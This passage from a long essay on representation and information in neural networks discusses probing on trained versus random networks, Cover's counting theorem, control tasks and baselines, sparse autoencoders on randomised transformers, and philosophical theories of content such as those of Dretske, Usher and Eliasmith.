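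Probes sometimes do better on a random layer than on the input, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Preserving distances does not explain this, but random nonlinear units can also separate classes that were mixed together. XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ, is again an example. No linear classifier can compute it from the bits alone, but one can if it also receives u = ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5), a unit whose weights were chosen arbitrarily.

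| x₁ | x₂ | u | 2x₁ + x₂ − 5u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column equals XOR and is a linear function of the three numbers. Nobody chose the unit's weights for this purpose, and most other weights that make the unit respond nonlinearly to these inputs would also have worked. The unit leaves the Shannon information about XOR at 1 bit but raises the V-information for linear probes from 0 to 1 bit, without any training.

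### Cover's count

The example works because four points in three dimensions leave a linear classifier a great deal of freedom. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how much. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in two dimensions, no three on a line). There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points 0 or 1. The number of these labellings that a linear classifier with a bias (a constant term) can fit perfectly is

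C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

Cover's argument adds one point at a time. Each labelling that a classifier could already fit can be extended with at least one label for the new point. Both labels are possible if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, which is true for C(N, d−1) of the labellings. So C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). The formula gives all 8 labellings for three points in a plane, and 14 of the 16 for four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the missing two are XOR and its opposite.

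When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ⁻¹, so the classifier can fit all 2ᴺ labellings. Many language models, including GPT-2 Small, have a state of 768 numbers at each position. The table shows what share of labellings a linear probe can fit on states of this size.

| Labelled points | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| Up to 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
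| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

A probe with 769 or fewer training examples will therefore fit any property, even the results of coin tosses, as long as the states are in general position. Lossless random layers usually meet this condition if they are nonlinear. A linear layer doesn't increase the number of examples a probe can fit in this way, because multiplying 300-dimensional word vectors by a random matrix with 4,096 rows leaves them in a 300-dimensional subspace. This is why Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's observation for nonlinear mappings.

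Cover's count applies to fitting the training examples, not to predicting new ones. If 769 sentences are labeled by coin toss, a linear probe will fit every label, but it will correctly predict only about half the labels of new sentences. A perfect training score in a high-dimensional state therefore means very little. The count cannot explain a high score on held-out examples, which requires some regularity connecting them to the training examples.

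The molecule experiment illustrates the difference. A S and colleagues used 80% of their molecules, about 25,600, for training, and the networks' states had 256 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on such states could fit half of all possible labellings of 514 molecules, but almost no labellings of 25,600. When the researchers shuffled the labels for the yes-or-no properties, probes on the trained network's states scored at chance on new molecules. Since the untrained network had the same number of dimensions and was tested with the same molecules, its high scores on the real labels must come from regularities in chemistry that its random layers preserved.

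More dimensions can also improve accuracy on new examples, up to a point. When Wieting and Kiela increased their random states from 4,096 to 24,576 numbers, the echo state network's accuracy at classifying questions by type rose from 87.9% to 92.2%. On a few other tasks, some of the random encoders appeared to overfit at the largest sizes. A wide random layer gives a linear probe many nonlinear functions of the input to combine, which makes the probe a fairly powerful learner. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who made random features popular in machine learning, said that on gloomier days they reacted to a problem being solved with random features by concluding that it was trivial.

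Cover's count also helps explain the LSTM results. A probe can memorize the tags of many word combinations from an untrained LSTM's random states, but it must first see those combinations in its training data. When Zhang and Bowman reduced the labelled data to 1%, the untrained LSTM's states helped the probe little with combinations it had not seen, while the trained LSTMs' states helped much more.

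### Features of randomised transformers

A method that needs no labels might be less likely than a probe to give positive results on random weights. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of these models. Some randomised versions had the weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

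To score each feature, a language model read texts in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation of what the feature responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether marks on other texts correctly showed where the feature was active. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the randomised versions scored lower for the smallest models.

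Heap and colleagues included a control in which a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared. Its features scored near chance. So the randomised models' scores depend on each token always having the same input vector, as it does in the ordinary trained models but not in the control.

Random weights can preserve features. Suppose an input x is a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by W gives Wx = (WD)z. The output has the same sparse coefficients z with a new dictionary, WD, so a sparse autoencoder could in principle recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

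Randomised models do not always do so well. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, so even the raw tokens have a sparse structure that people find meaningful. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to one symbol.

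A S and colleagues found features in their trained molecule network that each responded almost only to a single halogen, such as chlorine or bromine. They point out that nobody has yet checked whether a sparse autoencoder would find the same features in the untrained network. Given the results for Pythia, it might well find them.

### What random weights do not provide

Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature was active on one token or on many different ones. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. The scores can be similar despite this difference because an explanation such as "responds to the word 'river'" can get an excellent score in either kind of model.

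Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, obtained a result that seems to contradict the success of decoding from untrained networks. They read each dimension of a language model's state separately and kept only its sign. For each of 175 concepts, such as birds, metals or emotions, they looked for dimensions whose sign distinguished a set of example tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5, and one that separates the tokens perfectly scores 1. They counted a concept as discoverable if at least one dimension scored 0.75 or more.

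| Model | Discoverable concepts, trained | Discoverable concepts, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

Nalagatla and colleagues searched the untrained models for concepts without using labels, and 200 attempts in each model gave a single candidate. It grouped tokens with no obvious meaning in common, including "widely", "itched" and "installed". They conclude that readable dimensions require training, and that the doubts about sparse autoencoders on random models do not apply to their method.

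Nalagatla and colleagues used one random seed per model, and their method made a negative result likely. They gave the models one token at a time, after a start-of-text marker. In an untrained model each token's vector is random, so "sparrow" has no more in common with "owl" than with "Tuesday", and later layers can't connect them without context. The best dimensions in untrained Gemma and Qwen scored about 0.6 on average. In the trained models, even random groups of tokens could reach about 0.63 to 0.65, because there were thousands of dimensions to choose from.

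The two studies are therefore compatible. Under Heap and colleagues' scoring, a feature can count even if it responds to a single token, and a random model has plenty of those. Nalagatla and colleagues require one dimension to respond alike to many tokens with related meanings, and random weights are set without regard to meaning. A probe on the full state of an untrained model could still learn a concept by memorising its tokens, but it would have no basis for classifying tokens it had never seen.

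Sentence encoders show a similar division. The next table compares the best of Wieting and Kiela's three random encoders with the better of two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. It gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on some of the properties that Wieting and Kiela tested. Even the random encoders used trained word vectors.

| Property of the sentence | Best random encoder | Best trained encoder |
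|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| Its length, in six ranges | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| Whether its subject is singular or plural | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| The tense of its main verb | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Its top-level grammatical structure | 76.2% | 82.1% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 63.1% | 68.9% |
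| Whether an unsuitable noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.7% | 54.5% |

Random encoders do best on properties that depend mainly on which words are present. They are 5 to 7 points behind on properties that depend on word order, structure or whether a word fits its context. Architecture provides some sensitivity to order. The echo state network scores 62.9% on detecting swapped neighbouring words, ahead of InferSent at 57.3%, while pooling random projections, which ignores order, scores 49.8%. No random encoder does better than guessing on the last property in the table.

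Premise 3 is therefore true for many but not all of the properties that researchers have probed. Random weights preserve the identity of words and atoms, some information about their order, and properties that a probe can work out from these with enough labelled examples. Training is needed for a network's states to group different words by meaning, reflect whether a word fits its context, or let a probe learn grammar from a few hundred sentences. Shannon information does not measure this difference, because an untrained lossless layer already carries all the information its input has about these properties.

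## What remains of a probe's score after a baseline is subtracted

Probes often succeed on untrained networks, so a high score alone is little evidence of what training achieved. A common reply to premise 3 of the triviality argument is that only the excess over a baseline counts. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, for example, all that would count on parts of speech is the best trained LSTM's 3.2-point lead over an untrained one. Researchers have also used other baselines, including vectors that identify a word without its context and tasks with made-up labels.

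### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method, using made-up labels to separate what a probe finds in a state from what it memorises during its own training. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word from the state and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

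They built a second control task for dependency edges. In the real task, the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The control task again assigns each vocabulary word a rule at random, and the word follows that rule wherever it appears: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs.

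| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edge | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

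On parts of speech, the probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. On dependency edges, the same probe learned the random rules slightly better than English grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes at the time, rarely helped.

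Selectivity can also separate a trained network from an untrained one when accuracy does not. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors and probed it for parts of speech with the 1,000-unit probe. Accuracy was 97.1% for the untrained LSTM and 97.0% for ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 1.6 and 8.8 respectively. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, so the probe can memorise each word's tag, whereas on ELMo's second layer it has to rely more on other information.

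Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation. The best probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in the training data, and the most common tag for any new word. A researcher who maximises selectivity therefore chooses a probe that is bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many facts about individual words. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, since even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has the same random tag everywhere.

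The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the large probe tended to label words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspect the large probe combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the proper name, and so might misrepresent what ELMo itself encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the large probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what the state contains.

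If the aim is to estimate Shannon information, Pimentel and colleagues are right. Once Hewitt and Liang have drawn the random tags, each word determines its tag, so any state that identifies the word carries complete information about the tag. Under the information-only criterion, ELMo's states therefore represent a labelling that Hewitt and Liang made up after ELMo was trained. The states lack no information about the tags, so subtracting the control score can't correct for missing information. Hewitt and Liang themselves recognise that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task, given a lossless encoding and enough data.

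*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption based on its experiments. Its probe, which elicits labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity of any probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a network's states cannot encode random labels.

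Selectivity still measures how much harder random tags are to learn than real ones for a given probe and dataset. If the states of different nouns have something in common, a probe can learn "noun" from some of them and apply it to the rest, which it can't do with random tags.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues preferred the baseline described earlier, which keeps a word's identity and removes its context. They compared multilingual BERT with two kinds of context-free vector. FastText vectors are trained on large amounts of text and take account of the parts of words, while one-hot vectors are arbitrary labels for words. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

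The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its dependency label, which is its grammatical relation to the word it depends on. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love", so a word's dependency label varies more with context than its part of speech does. The estimated gain is the probe's loss with the baseline vectors minus its loss with BERT's states. The table shows this gain as a percentage of the label's entropy.

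| Language | Words in training data | Part of speech: gain over fastText | Part of speech: gain over one-hot | Dependency label: gain over fastText | Dependency label: gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 73,000 | −2.0% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 19.0% |
| Czech | 1,173,000 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| English | 204,000 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 19.9% |
| Finnish | 163,000 | −2.0% | 17.1% | 2.2% | 26.0% |
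| Indonesian | 97,000 | −0.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 18.0% |
| Korean | 296,000 | 8.8% | 27.0% | 8.7% | 26.4% |
| Marathi | 3,000 | 4.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Tamil | 6,000 | −3.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| Telugu | 5,000 | −0.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 20.9% |
| Turkish | 38,000 | −4.2% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Urdu | 109,000 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 11.9% |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9%. For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven, but its largest gain, in English, was only about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what a network does with context.

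The negative gains look impossible. If BERT's state identifies the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then by the data processing inequality it carries at least as much information about the label as the word does. But a probe's loss also includes a penalty for the probe's own imperfection. If D_BERT and D_word are the penalties for the two probes, then, apart from sampling error,

estimated gain = true gain + D_word − D_BERT.

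For Turkish parts of speech, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, so the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, D_BERT must exceed D_word by at least 0.13 bits. With the available Turkish data, the probe came closer to the ideal on fastText's vectors than on BERT's states.

Positive gains include the same two penalties, which can be large. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word and nothing else, so they carry the same information. Yet for English parts of speech, the loss was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.64 bits with one-hot vectors. This gap of 0.25 bits is larger than the 0.16 bits by which BERT beat fastText. The gap between the two baselines is also larger than BERT's gain over fastText for parts of speech in the other ten languages, and for dependency labels in all but English and Urdu. Words missing from the training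 data probably account for part of the gap, because a one-hot vector gives the probe no clue about such a word, while fastText can place it near words that share its ending.

### Comparing two lossless networks

With an untrained network as the baseline, the true difference can be exactly zero. If the states under study are lossless in both networks, each carries all the input's information about the property, and the formula reduces to

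loss (untrained) − loss (trained) = D_untrained − D_trained.

The measured difference then depends entirely on how far each probe falls short of the ideal. It reflects what a particular kind of decoder can learn from a finite number of examples, not how much information each network carries. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probes' labelled data to 1%, the trained LSTM's lead over the untrained one in part-of-speech tagging grew from 3.2 points to 20.3, although neither network had changed.

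Without a baseline, every lossless layer meets the information-only criterion whenever the input does. Suppose we add a baseline, so that a trained layer counts as representing a property only if it carries more Shannon information about that property than the same layer of an untrained network. If both layers are lossless, the excess is zero for every property, so the trained layer represents nothing. Using word vectors as the baseline doesn't help, because the true excess is then what context adds to the word, and this is the same for lossless trained and untrained networks. The reply to premise 3 therefore works only if the excess is measured in what a probe can extract.

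A probe can extract different amounts of information from two states that carry the same amount, simply because the classes are further apart in one of them. Suppose two networks each encode whether a subject is plural in a single number, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. In one network the number is 0.5 or −0.5, and in the other it is 4 or −4. Both states carry 1 bit. If a logistic probe can multiply the number by at most 1, its loss is 0.68 bits on the first network and 0.03 bits on the second, so it appears to find 0.32 and 0.97 bits. A probe that could multiply by 1,000 would find almost the full bit in both. Choi and colleagues propose this kind of separation between classes, called the margin, as a measure of how good a representation is.

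Another option is to build the decoder or the amount of data into the measure, which then describes how accessible the information is to a specified learner. Pimentel and Cotterell plot Bayesian mutual information against the number of labelled examples. In English, probes needed far more examples to extract parts of speech from random word vectors than from fastText's, but the two curves had nearly met by the end, as they should if the true information is equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the states. This can be calculated by adding up the probe's losses as it predicts each batch of examples after training only on earlier ones, so slow learning raises the total. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy together with the probe's complexity,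 because either alone can mislead. For example, the simplest probes do better with one-hot vectors than with BERT's states.

### Correlated properties

A probe can also score well on a property because the state encodes something that goes along with it. Suppose a company keeps a collection of help-desk messages. Half of them contain a question mark (Z₁), customers wrote half of them (Z₂), and the two properties agree in 90% of messages. If a probe can read Z₁ perfectly from a network's state H, then

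I(Z₂;H) ≥ I(Z₂;Z₁) ≥ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The first step follows from the data processing inequality because the probe computes Z₁ from H. For the second, once we know whether a message contains a question mark, the only remaining uncertainty about its author is whether the two properties agree. They agree 90% of the time, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A probe that detects question marks and predicts "customer" whenever it finds one will therefore be right 90% of the time, even if the state doesn't encode authorship separately.

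With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the information-only criterion implies that this state represents who wrote the message. In another collection, where customers ask as many questions as staff, the question mark would carry no information about the author, even though the network would be the same. Agreement of 99% would guarantee 0.92 bits and agreement of 60% only 0.03 bits, so a high threshold excludes weak correlations but not strong ones.

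Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this problem. A probe trained on random labels instead of authors would get about half of the new messages right, so the authorship probe would have a selectivity of about 40 points. That score could come entirely from the question mark, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the state "genuinely encodes the target property". An untrained baseline has the same weakness. Suppose a probe for question marks is right 60% of the time in the untrained network and always right in the trained one, and its errors are unrelated to the author. Accuracy on authorship would rise from 58% to 90%, an excess of 32 points, even if training had improved only the encoding of question marks.

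A better control holds the correlated property fixed. Among messages that all contain a question mark, a probe that detects only question marks can't tell customers from staff. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a state, meaning inserting it into another run of the model, will succeed. Patches from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position alone therefore can't explain the probes'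 success. But this method only controls for correlated properties that a researcher has thought of and can label.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) studied properties that can be decoded from a network even though they are irrelevant to the task it was trained for. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they showed that probes can extract properties that a network does not use to produce its output, for example because it inherited them from its word vectors. We would expect this of lossless layers, which cannot discard any information. If the trained word vectors encode such a property and random ones do not, a probe on a later layer may also score higher in the trained network than in an untrained one, even if that layer only passes the property along.

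### Testing against explicit alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and proposes that researchers test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis about the network's computation.

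For a probe, the simplest alternative is that a network with random weights would do just as well. The researcher creates B randomised versions of the network, trains a probe on each, and counts the number k that score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. The p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 100 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 it is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

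The paper applies this test to BERT by comparing it with 100 randomised versions. Linear probes for the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already easy to read from the word vectors and is still present after random layers.

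In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160M, a small language model, at the places' names. The experiment used a more specific baseline, which kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the blocks after them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes on the last randomised layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's final layers did significantly better than those on the randomised ones. So the trained blocks made location somewhat easier to predict, but a large part of the score came from the word vectors. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the whole score to whichever layer they probed.

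Tests like these can settle whether a stated alternative would produce an equally high score. If it would, the score is no evidence against that alternative. If it would not, the researcher can reject the alternative, but the conclusion depends on which alternative was tested. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on one with fully random weights, training made the property easier for that probe to extract. If it scores higher than on a network with trained word vectors but random later blocks, the trained later blocks contributed. Neither result shows that a lossless network gained Shannon information.

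*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, and better baselines do not help choose between them. Suppose two networks have identical states at some layer, but the later layers of one use whether the subject is plural while those of the other ignore it. Any probe of that layer will get the same score on both networks, and randomised versions of the earlier layers will give the same baseline. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

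## How philosophical theories of information fare

Since the 1980s, most philosophers who explain representation in terms of information have required something more than information. Applying their theories to a lossless layer shows how much each extra requirement achieves.

### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske set out the best-known theory in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a limitation of Shannon's theory. Mutual information is an average over many signals, so it measures how much information a channel carries but not what a particular signal tells us. There is no meaningful average, he writes, of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defines information for single signals:

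A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone.

For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes this certain. Background knowledge matters because one observer can learn more than another from the same signal. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight did not move to a certain square. If she knows that pieces already occupy all but one of the other squares it could have moved to, she also learns where the knight is.

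In the toy network of the first section, the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the lossless layer 3x + 1 is in state 7 only when the input is 2. State 7 therefore makes it certain that the input is 2, is positive, has size 2 and is not −1. Each fact about the input corresponds to the set of inputs for which it holds. Eight of the 16 possible sets contain 2. One of these, the set of all four inputs, gives the observer no new information, so state 7 carries seven pieces of information. With N possible inputs, each state of a lossless layer, trained or untrained, carries 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 pieces, which is every fact about the input that the observer did not already know.

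The definition is stricter about facts that the input doesn't determine. In the previous section's help-desk example, 90% of messages with a question mark came from customers. Under this definition, a question mark doesn't carry the information that a customer wrote the message, and it wouldn't even if the figure were 99%. The information-only criterion, with a threshold of 0.5 bits, gave the opposite result.

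Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together, since two independent facts that each have a probability of 0.91 have a joint probability of only 0.83. A lower threshold would also break what he calls the xerox principle, by which C carries the information that A if C carries the information that B and B carries the information that A. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary, and information would lose its connection with knowledge. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, nobody can know that a ball is red just because it came from the bag.

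The information-only criterion has the same problem with copies. Suppose a noisy device copies a fair bit with an error rate of 1%, and a second device copies the copy with the same error rate. Each copy carries 0.92 bits of information about the bit it was made from, but the second copy carries only 0.86 bits about the original. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, each copy represents its source, but the second copy does not represent the original bit.

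Dretske also requires the connection to be lawful. If one person's phone happened to ring whenever a stranger dialled someone else's number, the ringing would carry no information about the stranger. This requirement also excludes the coin-toss labels for a fixed collection of photographs, which met the information-only criterion. Each photograph determines its label, but no law connects the two.

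Critics have objected to the demand for certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called it a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske defends it by arguing that we always judge information against background conditions that we treat as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, but we ignore this when we say what we can learn from its reading. The requirement is easier to defend for a deterministic network than for a voltmeter or a brain, because the weights are fixed and, as long as the computer works correctly, each input produces its state with certainty. Every lossless layer therefore meets Dretske's definition for every fact that its input determines.

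### Content as the most specific information

Dretske did not think that carrying information was enough for having a belief. Thermometers and radios also carry information, which he described as the raw material from which minds developed. In his 1981 book, he identified a structure's content with the most specific piece of information it carries, the one from which all the others follow. The table applies this condition to three states of the toy network.

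| Layer and state | Inputs that produce the state | Pieces of information carried | Most specific information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1, state 7 | 2 | 7 | The input is 2 |
| ReLU, state 0 | −2, −1 | 3 | The input is negative |
| x², state 4 | −2, 2 | 3 | The size of the input is 2 |

The most specific information in a lossless layer is always the exact input. Where the information-only criterion gives a full layer of a language model too many contents, this condition would therefore give it only the exact prompt, and nothing more general, such as that the subject is plural. That content is also the same at every lossless layer, trained or untrained, and in the text itself, so it cannot describe what any layer contributes.

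Dretske would probably accept this result. He distinguishes seeing, in which the senses hold a great deal of information together, from recognising, in which the mind selects one piece and drops the rest. Someone who glances at 28 people in a well-lit room receives the information that there are 28, but will not believe that there are 28 without counting. "Until information is deleted," he writes, "nothing corresponding to recognition, classification, or identification has occurred." He says that a computer that only passed on the information it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer".

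This is harder to accept for i-RevNet, the invertible image classifier. On Dretske's view, it recognises nothing until the final steps, which delete information to produce its class scores. Yet those steps are simple, and they succeed only because the earlier layers have already separated the classes.

The condition gives better results for some parts of a layer. In the earlier XOR example, a lossless layer replaced the bits x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). The first new unit carries information only about whether the bits differ, so this is its content. But adding even a tiny multiple of x₂ to the unit would make its content the exact input. A direction that a linear probe uses to separate singular from plural subjects will usually have the same problem, because most prompts give slightly different values along it.

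Dretske also uses learning to explain misrepresentation. A signal cannot carry false information, so information alone cannot explain how BERT might represent "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun. Dretske proposes that a structure acquires the role of carrying certain information during learning and can later fail in that role. If a child who has learned to identify birds sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure that developed to carry information about birds has misrepresented the aeroplane. Artiga and Sebastián write in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that most philosophers think this proposal still fails, partly because the same difficulties arise during the learning period.

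Learning also matters when one property always comes with another. Any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. To find out which of these a child has learned to recognise, Dretske suggests testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. Which concept the child has depends on which properties of the signal cause the child's response. Because information alone can't distinguish the two concepts, his theory already relies on causes as well.

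### The strongest statistical link

Later informational theories dropped the demand for certainty and compared probabilities instead. Marius Usher proposed one of them in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). In the form that Artiga and Sebastián give it, a state R represents S if both of these conditions hold:

P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other candidate S′

P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other state R′

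On Usher's theory, a brain state represents dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or cats do, and if it is a better sign of a dog than any other brain state. A state that responds to all mammals fails the second condition for dogs. Usher based the conditions on Shannon's theory. The link between a state R and a thing S that it might represent is log₂ [P(R|S)/P(R)], the quantity that mutual information averages. For a given state, the link is largest for the S with the highest P(R|S).

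On a lossless layer, the first condition favours the exact input. If only one input x produces the state R, then for any fact F that is true of x,

P(R|F) = p(x)/p(F).

The probability of a state given a fact is higher when the fact is rarer. In the toy network, state 7 has a probability of 1 given that the input is 2, but only ½ given that the input is positive.

Considering only general properties would avoid this result, but what a state represents would then depend on which properties are considered. If the only candidates are "singular" and "plural", the state for a sentence with a plural subject represents "plural", because sentences with singular subjects never produce it. If the candidates are "past tense" and "present tense", the same state represents the sentence's tense, and the same holds for any other distinction that the sentence settles.

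The second condition compares states, but no version of it favours one lossless layer over another. If two layers are lossless, their states for the same prompt both make that prompt certain, so neither state is a better sign of it. If the condition requires one state to do strictly better than all its rivals, neither layer represents the prompt. If it allows ties, or compares only states within the same layer, every lossless layer represents it.

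Artiga and Sebastián raise the same problem for brains. They consider an infant who sees and hears an object moving, so a network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both carry information about its path. According to the theory, the network that is the less reliable sign of the path does not represent it, but researchers who study how the senses support each other assume that both networks do.

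On Chris Eliasmith's similar theory, a neural response refers to the causally related thing that has the highest statistical dependence with it across all conditions. This theory works better for small parts of a network. A unit that detects question marks in the help-desk messages shares 1 bit with the presence of a question mark and only 0.53 bits with whether a customer wrote the message. Its content is therefore the question mark, as one would hope.

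However, the strongest link is often with something too close to the state itself. The question-mark unit also shares its full bit with any earlier unit that passed the signal on. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity is probably linked more closely to activity in earlier visual areas than to faces, so the theory would imply that it represents those areas. Eliasmith replies that a state cannot refer to something if an internal computation explains the link between them. In a network, this rule would exclude earlier layers. Artiga and Sebastián object that some brain states do represent other brain states, which the rule would wrongly exclude, and that a face-like object that is not a face would still qualify.

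They also use the example of droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose a predator enters a warning state with probability 0.6 when it meets either insect. Neither link is stronger, so on the theory the state cannot represent bees, even though danger from bees explains why the predator avoids both. Artiga and Sebastián add that the theory would let us change what a state represents by killing some bees. But the number of bees does not cause the problem here. Killing some would not change how reliably a bee triggers the state, so the two links would still be equal.

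### Skyrms and information everywhere

In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms counts far more signals as carrying information than Dretske does. According to *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms holds that a signal carries information about part of the world if it changes the probabilities of that part's possible states. He takes the signal's content to be the whole pattern of changes, which can be written as a list of log ratios, log₂ [p(s|signal)/p(s)], one for each possible state s.

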